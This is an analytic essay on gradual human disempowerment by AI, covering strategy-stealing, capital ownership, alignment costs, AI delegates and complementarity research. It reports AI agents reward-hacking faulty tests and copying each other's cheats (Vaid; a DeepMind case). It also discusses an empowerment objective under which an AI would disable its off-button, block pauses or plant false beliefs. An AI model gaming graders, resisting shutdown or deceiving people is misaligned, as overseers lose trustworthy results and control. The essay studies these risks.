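Spelled out in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People own nearly all the world's resources when AI starts to replace them.
2. The AI systems that work for people are as capable as any rival's.
3. With their help, people can invest as profitably as any rival.
4. Property rights hold.
5. So people keep their share of the world's resources, and their influence with it.

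None of this requires anyone to have a job. One commenter on the announcement imagined a company that spends $5,000 a month on one person and $5,000 on five AI workers, while its competitor spends all $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the competitor. The example explains why people would lose their jobs, but not their wealth, since they could own the competitor.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy a rival uses to gain influence, and so keep their share. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, named it in his 2019 post "The strategy-stealing assumption". The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts. The proof shows that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that strategy.

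The argument applies to AI by symmetry. Suppose people control 90 units of resources and a rival AI controls 10. Suppose also that the people are divided into nine groups with 10 units each, and that every group has an AI as good as the rival. Each group can then do whatever the rival does, so no group should end up with less than the rival, and people together should keep about nine-tenths of all resources.

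The symmetry can fail if both sides can lose in the same conflict. Suppose people hold resources worth 50 to them, and a rival demands 20 and threatens, if refused, to do something with an even chance of destroying everything. If people believe the threat, refusing leaves them with 25 on average and giving in leaves them with 30. They can't easily make the same kind of threat, because a rival who knows how much they care about the world's survival won't believe they would risk it. Tom Davidson mentions another exception in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. If a vote decides how to use a resource, a small minority can't copy the majority's strategy.

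### Owners and everyone else

People collectively own nearly everything, but most individuals own too little to live on. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* says that 7 per cent of US tax returns report rental income, and that most of those people couldn't live off the rent. This is a crude measure because rent is only one kind of income from capital, but it suggests that few people could stop working.

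Good AI advice would not close the wealth gap. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the argument that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, and nobody can catch up by working hard or founding a company. If the economy and all savings grew a thousandfold, someone with $20,000 would have $20 million, while someone with no savings would still have none. Someone who lost her job early might also have to sell her investments before most of the growth happened. Rudolf Laine adds in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI which replaces labour entrenches those who already have power.

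In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge accepts that humanity could live off the income from owning a vast AI economy, but he does not expect this to happen by default in a competitive economy, even if people own everything at the start. Kulveit cites the essay on how hard it is to hold a fund that tracks the whole economy while new technology is transforming it. For example, suppose an investor owns 1 per cent of every listed company. If new private companies grow to nine-tenths of the economy and the listed companies own no part of them, the investor's share of the economy falls to 0.1 per cent.

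One reply to Davidson pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. Davidson answered that the same rules would shut out most AI systems too, so they would mainly favour the people allowed to invest. He seems right, but that means the ownership argument applies only to a fairly small group.

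Duvenaud discussed the English aristocracy as a historical example with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. Yet they largely missed out on the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. They were free to copy the industrialists but mostly didn't, which counts against the assumption that people will use every strategy open to them. However, they had no superhuman adviser telling them to invest in industry, as people with aligned AI might.

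He also uses the example of kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British monarchs gave up powers with those examples in mind. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others, than like gradual disempowerment.

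### A one-off cost or a permanent one

David Krueger used a hypothetical contest between two groups to explain to Greenblatt why keeping humans in charge could be a competitive disadvantage. One group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. After a week, only the more powerful group survives. Krueger expects the first group to win, but he expects its human members to have lost power by then too.

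Greenblatt thinks the result depends on whether researchers have solved alignment. If they have, the cautious group's AI can seek power exactly as the other AI does and then let people decide how to use what it gains, so the group's chance of winning stays close to one half.

If they haven't, the cautious group has to spend time on safety. Greenblatt supposes that the group is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on safety. It is then still ahead in a third of cases. If that month of work has an even chance of making its AI trustworthy, the group wins and its people stay in charge in one case out of six. But Greenblatt would call the other outcomes ordinary failures to align AI, and doesn't think gradual disempowerment describes them well.

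He and Krueger disagree about whether the cost recurs. If a single delay costs the cautious side 10 per cent of its wealth relative to its rival, its relative wealth stays at 90 per cent of its starting level. If instead the obedient AI earns its owners 10 per cent a year and the less obedient AI earns 11 per cent, the cautious side's relative wealth falls to 64 per cent after 50 years and 16 per cent after 200.

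Davidson expects the burden of aligning AI to shrink. If AI is fairly well aligned, millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, and each improvement would make the next one easier. If they fail, he thinks the most likely reason is that they are sabotaging the work, in which case the danger is a conventional AI takeover. But he allows for a middle case in which alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable and takes on more complicated tasks.

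Krueger also expects that checking AI systems would still be expensive even if every system were perfectly aligned, because a careful owner needs strong evidence before trusting an AI with a company or an army. A careless owner who skips the checks saves that money and gets ahead if the AI happens to be aligned.

### Whose wishes the AI carries out

Many of the most powerful users of AI will be companies and governments. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit argued that their AI systems would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. His example is Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although the King has little say over how much it collects or who spends the money.

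Kulveit sees two possibilities for AI in government. If it serves the state as a whole, officials will end up rubber-stamping decisions that no human really made. If it serves a particular president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

Davidson doubts that the people in charge would lose control. He thinks a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and he argues that if alignment works, truthful advisers will warn them about what they are going to lose in time for them to change their systems' goals. Greenblatt makes the same point about shareholders and board members, who would vote against any change that took away their power. Kulveit replies that leaders already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them, and that a chief executive who stopped serving the company would soon lose the job.

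Davidson accepts that everyone outside the elite might lose influence. This could happen without a coup if elites let competition and cultural change take their course. He guesses that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The number comes from rough notes written after a couple of days' thought, so it is best read as a ranking of his worries. The ranking may not matter much to most people, because alignment that keeps only a few dozen people in charge would not protect the influence of the other eight billion.

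Duvenaud argues that democracy could fail even if every citizen had a perfectly loyal AI. He thinks whichever party wins an election will face the same competition from other states and companies, so it won't be able to slow automation much, whatever it promised. He also thinks mass unemployment would make protest harder for states to tolerate. People with jobs can't block roads all day, but if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do and AI to help them organise, he thinks a state that allowed protest on today's terms would collapse. Wiblin noticed a tension in people losing power because they had become better at making trouble, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. Governments would have more reason to restrict people's freedom, and less to lose by it once the economy no longer needed people to travel to work.

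Duvenaud also expects citizens to turn on each other. Today a worker can usually earn more without taking anything from her neighbour, but if everyone lived on payments from a fixed public budget, each extra dollar for one person would come from somebody else. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support. Citizens might still join forces to demand a bigger budget, as Duvenaud conceded, and AI could help them.

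Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thinks that people would lose control after solving alignment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he describes them voluntarily giving AI more and more power. In the comments on that essay, Greenblatt tried to work out whether the thesis's proponents expected that most people would never get AI aligned to them, or that people would lose out even if they did. One of the paper's co-authors confirmed that they meant the second. Even fully aligned AI delegates might fail to solve collective action problems.

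Suppose two countries can each keep people in charge of their armies or hand command to AI. If both keep people in charge, the outcome is worth 3 to each. If both automate, it is worth 1 to each. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A loyal AI that advises only one country will recommend automation, because that is better for its country whatever the other does. If each country follows such an AI, both get 1 instead of 3, even though neither AI has disobeyed or deceived anyone.

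Loyal AI could also help the two countries agree not to automate. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy, because few leaders would need to agree, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help verify their promises. But one country's AI might be unable to trust the other's without inspecting its code and training data, and the other country could refuse the inspection for fear of spying. A co-author of the paper added that cooperation creates gains with no obviously fair way to divide them. Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on how difficult coordination is, and considers it possible that people will knowingly walk into a trap.

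### Saving and spending

Even if people invest as well as their rivals and coordinate perfectly, they will want to spend some of their money. Suppose two groups earn the same return on their wealth. One spends 3 per cent of its wealth every year, and the other spends nothing. The first group's wealth relative to the second's then falls by 3 per cent a year, whatever the return. After 50 years it is

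$$0.97^{50}\approx 0.22$$

or about 22 per cent of what it was.

At a 10 per cent return, the spenders' wealth still grows about 26-fold over the 50 years, while the other group's grows about 117-fold. The spenders' share of total wealth falls slowly if they start far enough ahead. If people began with 99 per cent of all wealth and the group that spends nothing began with 1 per cent, people would have 96 per cent after 50 years, about half after 150 and about 1 per cent after 300.

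They could stop the decline by limiting their spending. If they started by spending 3 per cent of their wealth and never raised the amount, with a 10 per cent return their relative wealth would fall to 70 per cent of its original level and stay there. They would have to keep roughly the same standard of living for ever while becoming thousands of times richer. Some people would manage this, but a whole society might not.

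Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. This would give people a lasting income, but it wouldn't preserve their share of total wealth. If they spent all the interest, their wealth would stay the same while the wealth of people who spent nothing grew. With a 10 per cent return, the ratio of their wealth to the non-spenders' wealth would fall to less than 1 per cent of its original value within 50 years.

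The example needs a rival that saves nearly everything, and Davidson doubts that AI systems would do so. Anyone can run more copies of an AI, so competition should push an AI's wages down to the cost of the computing power it runs on, leaving nothing to save. If AIs did earn more than that, he thinks the state could tax their income at more than 50 per cent. A commenter objected that, by the same logic, competition should stop companies from growing, yet some earn more than they spend and build a lasting lead. The rival could also be a human heir who lives cheaply and reinvests everything. That heir would overtake the others in the same way, which would concentrate power among people instead of moving it to AI.

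### If the economy grows faster than people's share shrinks

Another reply accepts that people's share of wealth will fall but holds that total wealth will grow by more than enough to make up for it. If people own practically everything today, and their share falls to 1 per cent while the economy grows a thousandfold, they will be ten times richer. Matthew Barnett gave a historical version of this reply in a comment on the announcement by Kulveit and colleagues. He wrote that groups often lose relative power as an economy grows, and that few people think it was bad that the aristocracy did.

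This is a good answer to the fear of absolute disempowerment, in which people can't secure their basic needs. Greenblatt points out that feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of world output today, and would cost a smaller fraction of a larger economy. But this doesn't address relative disempowerment. Someone who owns 1 per cent of a company may receive an enormous dividend, but she can't choose the directors if the owners of the other 99 per cent vote together. People with 1 per cent of the world's wealth would be in the same position in funding a political campaign, deciding what to build or fighting a war.

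They would also depend on the other 99 per cent to stay rich. If AI-run businesses bid the price of land up a hundredfold, people with ten times the money could afford only a tenth as much land as before. Duvenaud told Wiblin that there might be a long and comfortable period before anything like this happened. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre. After enough growth, the government or others in the economy start to see this as selfish, because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent for ever.

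Barnett's comparison with the aristocrats is strongest for people who don't mind whether humans or AI systems shape the future, because the aristocrats lost power to other humans. Barnett himself asks whether peaceful human disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view, which is a question about values that economic growth doesn't settle.

### Whether goodness can compete

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, assumes that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because work can serve the values of someone other than the worker. A parent who hires a security guard, for example, uses someone else's labour to protect a child. AI could likewise do all the work in service of human values. Carlsmith asks whether goodness can compete, meaning whether those values would themselves be a handicap.

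In an arms race, both sides spend money on weapons that they would rather spend on something else, so both would gain from an agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems of this kind, because better technology may make agreements easier to reach and enforce.

He finds it harder to see a solution when a rival's values give it an advantage. He imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can. Such agents might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. People could copy this strategy only by destroying most of the galaxy they wanted to live in. The agents would also refuse any agreement to slow down, because fast growth is all they want. In this case, the strategy-stealing assumption fails even though everyone's AI is perfectly aligned.

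More ordinary values can also be a handicap. A group that refuses to lie, stops to reflect, or has fragile human bodies to protect may lose to one that doesn't. People also want wealth partly to use it, so they will always be tempted to save less than a rival that wants wealth for its own sake.

Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the one possible rival with exactly the right advantage. Somebody would have to create agents that care only about growth, or competition would have to produce them. Duvenaud thinks competition would, because evolutionary pressure favours whatever grows. Even then, slower groups might keep what they had if defending territory turned out to be much easier than taking it, but nobody knows whether it would be, especially between galaxies. The argument is more persuasive about companies and states, which already compete and give up some of what people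 value to win.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit wrote to Davidson that he took it to mean that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. If it instead means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, Kulveit agrees that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require either misalignment or a concentration of power among humans. This stronger meaning comes close to assuming that the problem is solved. But Davidson replied that even on Kulveit's weaker meaning, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute.

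The word "aligned" is also unclear when a person's wishes conflict. A minister may want her country to flourish in 20 years and also want to hear today that her policies are working. An AI that flatters her gives her one of the things she wants. Davidson's own attempt to rescue the thesis relies on this kind of conflict. In his scenario, companies find that customers prefer flattering AI, stop selling the truthful kind, and eventually deceive themselves as well. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks it unlikely on a large scale because companies' own employees would have strong reasons to want the truth. The researcher Steve Byrnes is less sure that good advice would help, and has collected examples of leaders who appoint or listen to bad advisers even though better ones are available.

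Researchers could test this part of the disagreement by giving experienced managers a simulated company and an AI adviser, which would warn half of them that a profitable choice will later make them lose control. If the warned managers mostly rejected that choice, Davidson and Greenblatt would have some evidence that people with truthful AI protect their own power. If they made it about as often as the unwarned managers, Duvenaud would have evidence that people can foresee a loss of control and still accept it. A simulation can't reproduce the fear of losing a real company, so the result would be suggestive at best.

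Developers could test the competing views of the alignment tax by giving the same long tasks to an AI team that people can check and correct and to one that runs unsupervised, then repeating the comparison with each new generation of models. Greenblatt's view implies that the performance gap will close once somebody has paid for the necessary research, while Krueger would expect it to persist or widen. Today's supervised teams may do better simply because AI still makes mistakes that people catch, so the trend would be more informative than any single result.

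It is harder to find out whether the people at the top really control their institutions. One test would be a case in which the head of a heavily automated agency orders its AI systems to do something that will shrink the agency's budget. A lasting effect would favour Davidson's view, while Kulveit's would be favoured if the agency's lawyers, performance targets and other AI systems weakened the order within a year. Researchers would need many such cases, including some from ordinary agencies for comparison, because human civil servants have long been able to weaken orders too.

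Davidson thinks much of this work can wait because disempowerment would be gradual, so people could study it as it happened, with better AI to help them. That is a reasonable way to set priorities if people will still be able to respond later. But they would be losing that ability in the meantime if the disempowerment spirals that Douglas and Cotton-Barratt describe are real.

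## Which alignment research would help

Most alignment research tries to make an AI do what its user or developer wants. If people can lose influence even with obedient AI, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the field needs other aims too. Researchers have started on several: training AI to protect people's power, giving each person an AI delegate, building AI that makes human work more valuable, and studying how AI systems behave in groups.

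### Training AI to protect human power

An AI that gives its user more power can take power away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't use them. They simulated such conflicts in small grid worlds, where an assistant moved boxes to help one simulated user while a bystander pursued its own goals. The assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, roughly how much the user's actions affected what happened next. Compared with a reference assistant, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments, depending on the set-up. More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander, and how often the bystander lost empowerment varied greatly with the assistant's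 objective.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that counts everyone. It starts from the measure of individual power described earlier, in which a higher exponent ζ gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably. To combine people, the AI calculates

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where *I* is the power of person *h* and ξ sets how much inequality matters. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 3 bits each. *P* is then 2. If one of them had 6 bits and the other had none, *P* would be about −0.02, and no further gain for the stronger person could lift it above 0.

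A higher ξ protects the weakest more. At ξ = 10, no gain for 1,023 people who start with one bit each can make up for taking away another person's only bit. At ξ = 33, that number is larger than the world's population. An AI with this objective would therefore score very badly if it helped a small elite disempower everyone else.

The AI also has to weigh the present against the future, which it does with

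$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later times less weight, η penalises periods when people have little power, and ρ penalises uncertainty about which future will occur. *L* is the long-term aggregate power that the AI tries to increase.

It does so by soft maximisation, which makes better actions more likely without always choosing the best one. The probability of an action *a* is proportional to $2^{\beta Q(a)}$, where *Q* is the long-term power the AI expects after taking it. If one action scores 1 bit higher than another, the AI is twice as likely to take it when β is 1 and 32 times as likely when β is 5. Heitzig and Potham choose this rule because their metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a strict maximiser would exploit those errors. The protection is limited, because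 an error that added 10 bits to a harmful action's score would make the AI about 1,000 times as likely to take it, even with β at 1.

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in several toy models. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make mistakes with long menus. For example, if a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option, and ζ is 2, the best menu has 19 options. The AI would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. For a person who gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, asking once raises her ability to get what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, after a small discount for the delay. Finally, the AI would make binding commitments about its behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

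Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The AI would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually let people pause it, unless the pause reduced their power too much. This is a serious problem for a society slowly becoming dependent on AI, because the more people rely on the system, the more reason it has to block a pause. Heitzig and Potham also admit that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate, and might gain power faster than people do, for instance through discoveries only it can understand. They aren't sure these effects are undesirable, because the AI would produce them only when doing so increased human power as the metric defines it.

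The definition also has a problem with voting. Suppose a million people vote between two plans. The metric averages over everyone else's possible goals, so a voter who wants either plan has about an even chance of getting it. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest, these two goals contribute about 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the sum used to calculate her individual power. If the AI cancels the vote and always imposes the first plan, they contribute 1² + 0² = 1. Her measured power rises because the result is now certain, even though she has lost her say. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring the collective power of every group instead, which might fix this, but even 40 people form about a trillion groups.

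Heitzig and Potham offer mathematical proofs and informal predictions, and plan to test the approach at scale later. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a learning experiment in a grid world. To look for evidence against the approach, researchers could give a small organisation an AI trained on this objective for a year. If the AI's score for human power rose while the staff became worse at catching planted errors or at working without the AI, the metric would be tracking something other than influence. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging dependence by making the AI plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against people.

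A much simpler version already works with real users. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. They cut human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the code after each cut was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if each word had a probability of 0.9 and the threshold was 0.3, it would write 11 words and then stop.

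In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them. This is good evidence that an AI can leave decisions to its user without becoming annoying. We can learn little from it about programmers' influence over their employers, who might respond to the better assistant by hiring fewer programmers.

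### Delegates that bargain for people

AI delegates would protect people's influence by making it cheap to negotiate and organise. The idea builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that private bargaining can sometimes settle a conflict better than the government can. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* uses the example of banana plantations that harm fishermen. Suppose some extra bananas would earn a plantation $100 and cost the fishermen $150. If the fishermen pay the plantation $125 not to grow them, both sides are $25 better off. But if finding each other, agreeing on a price and enforcing the deal costs $60, they won't make a deal, because that is more than the $50 they would gain between them.

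In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier expects AI to remove most of these costs. (He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) He imagines a delivery truck's AI paying a fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma, or choosing another route if the fee is too high. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the AI delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and demand a collective price. Today, the residents might never organise, because each has too little at stake to spend months on it.

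Even perfect delegates would need somebody to decide who starts with which rights. Suppose the residents value clean air at $2 million but can raise only $500,000, and polluting would save the factory $1 million. If the residents start with a right to clean air, the factory can't afford to buy it from them. If the factory starts with a right to pollute, the residents can't afford to stop it. So the air is clean only if the residents start with the right, even though the delegates negotiate perfectly in both cases. Krier accepts that the starting rights are a political choice, and would use equal votes instead of money for some community decisions.

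Bargaining among many parties may also fail to reach a stable agreement. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) discusses cases with three or more parties in which someone can always offer a better deal to part of the group. For example, suppose three firms can save $120 by cooperating, any two can save $90 without the third, and a firm alone saves nothing. If all three share equally, each gets $40. Two can then leave and take $45 each, and the third can offer one of them $50 to form a new pair. No division of the $120 prevents this, because every pair would need at least $90, which requires $135 in total. Faster delegates might only repeat this cycle faster, unless they could make binding contracts before anyone left. Coase thought such cases did little to reduce the practical value of his idea.

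A ruler can break a promise because no higher authority can enforce it. Krier hopes public records and automated audits would give rulers more to lose by breaking promises. Delegates also cannot bargain with someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, so Krier leaves such dangers to the state.

The more basic limit for gradual disempowerment is that delegates cannot create leverage. A worker's delegate can find every other worker and arrange a strike almost instantly, but the strike achieves nothing if the employer no longer needs the workers. Delegates would help people use the property, votes and rights they still have, and could help them defend these together, which would matter a lot while people have plenty of each.

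Real delegates will also be unequal. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether people can get an AI agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They argue that running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. Krier is less worried about inequality and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a billionaire who would gain little from a thousand phones might gain a lot from a thousand AI negotiators. Sharp and colleagues note that the gains from adding agents can diminish steeply when the agents are very alike, so the advantage may have a limit.

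In early experiments, people with weaker agents had modest losses. *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant and a negotiator*, published by the Oxford Martin School in October 2026, reports that a Stanford-led team had agents negotiate over real products. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 per cent of their profit. If the 2 per cent increase held for all shopping, a household spending $50,000 a year would lose about $1,000.

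Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when a weaker AI model bargains for them. The company interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each a budget of $100, and had AI agents do all the bargaining. It ran four copies of the market. In two of them, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

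The participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The participants were volunteers from one company trading small items, and might pay more attention to a salary or a house. Still, Krier expects competition to work because users quickly identify and abandon bad agents, which they can't do if a bad deal looks fair.

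Krier suggests that governments pay for basic delegates, much as they pay for public defenders. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another proposal, in which credentials ensure that an agent deals only with others of similar ability. This could work when one person sells furniture to another. But a tenant can't insist that her landlord use a weaker agent if ten other people want the flat.

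Housing would also be a good place to test the idea. Researchers could give tenants in randomly chosen buildings delegates as good as the landlord's. If rents and repairs improved, that would show that high bargaining costs had been holding the tenants back. If nothing changed because the landlord could easily find other tenants, that would count against delegates as a remedy for people who have lost their leverage.

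### Making human work more valuable

AI is complementary when it raises the value of human work instead of replacing it. Complementary AI would preserve the influence people have because others need them, which delegates cannot do. Douglas proposes benchmarks for teams of people and AI, so that developers would compete to build AI that works well with people. He says this is hard because training an AI to ask questions at the right moment is more difficult than training it to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted, and because tests with real people are expensive.

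A benchmark of this kind would need to report how much the person adds, as well as the team's score. Suppose an AI solves 70 of 100 problems alone and 80 with a person's help, and the next model solves 90 alone and 91 with help. The team's score has risen from 80 to 91, but the person's contribution has fallen from ten problems to one. A developer who maximised only the team's score could therefore get the highest score while making people redundant.

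Simulated people would reduce the cost. Ellis and colleagues used a language model to play the programmer, and their assistant's success rate on difficult problems was on average 192 per cent higher than with a standard training method. But a simulated programmer doesn't get bored, trust the assistant too much or forget how to program, so a high score might not carry over to real teams.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI research focuses too much on replacing people, and they set out an agenda for collaboration. They want "white-box agents", which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that people can step in partway through a task. For contrast, they imagine a world where coding agents produce only finished programs that no human can read, so programmers can accept or reject a program but not improve it. They think much of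 law, medicine and science is in a similar position today, because few public records show how experts in those fields reach their results. They also want agents that respond fast enough for conversation, since waiting 20 minutes for each answer turns collaboration into delegation.

White-box agents need detailed recordings of people at work, and companies can use the same recordings to train systems that replace those people. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies already collect such data to automate jobs. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, this kind of data drives automation. So the agenda could speed up the automation it is meant to redirect, unless workers have some control over what happens to the recordings.

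A commenter on Douglas's list objected more broadly that if full automation arrives soon anyway, complementarity research can at best delay it slightly or make people more productive for a short time, and it isn't obvious why either would help much. The commenter also doubted that the research would slow automation at all, because the best way to make AI more useful to people is probably to make it more capable in general. Another commenter added that most of the commercial value comes from removing people entirely, since a process that is 90 per cent automated still needs somebody on duty.

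Douglas agreed that full automation will probably come eventually. But he thinks the period when AI is better than people, and people with AI are better still, is especially valuable for getting important things done. If this period would normally last two years, better tools that started it a year earlier and kept people useful for a year longer would extend it to four. He also suspects that many developers build fully autonomous agents because they are the obvious target, and that some would build something else if they knew what to aim for. He said that few people were doing this work, but did not claim it was the most important.

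His reply is convincing if people use the extra time to secure influence that will outlast their usefulness, for example by passing laws while they can still strike. If they spend it earning good wages and leave everything else as it is, they will face the same problem a year later. Researchers can check the technical part of the argument sooner. They could compare AI designed for collaboration with ordinary AI over several generations of models, and measure how much a person adds to each. If the person's contribution disappeared equally fast in both, complementarity research would not be giving people extra time.

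### When AI systems copy each other

A company may soon have thousands of AI agents that mostly read each other's work. Even if each agent follows human rules when tested alone, the group might not. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how someone grades the work. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played.

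Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Agents were told not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could submit honest code and fail the test, report the problem, or write code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

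These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
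| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences suggest that agents treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid added one sentence telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. But agents also copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, probably because they learned a working method from them, so permission does not explain all of the cheating.

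Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. After three more rounds, the share of cheats had risen to 30 per cent when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

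Constantin (2026) reports a similar case from a Google DeepMind research project in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. The company gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14 per cent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Vaid notes that the agents who reported it had no way to stop it.

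These experiments show that AI systems can pick up something like a norm from each other within minutes, and that this norm can override a human's written rule. Researchers could use this finding to keep groups of agents under human control. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, a single warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2.

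These results are far from supporting a claim about society, because no people took part, every task was a programming problem, and honest agents had no way to pass. The norm was also fragile. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of other agents. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A culture that weakened human influence would have to last much longer, and Vaid did not measure whether anyone lost influence.

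The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. If a model like this followed human rules in many kinds of groups, ordinary training of individual models might be enough, and group alignment would hardly be a separate problem. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Good behaviour in one group may therefore not predict good behaviour in another.

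### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written statements that bear on human influence. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI made human agency one of five values for its models, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and its models should ordinarily take instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development. Anthropic reasons that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

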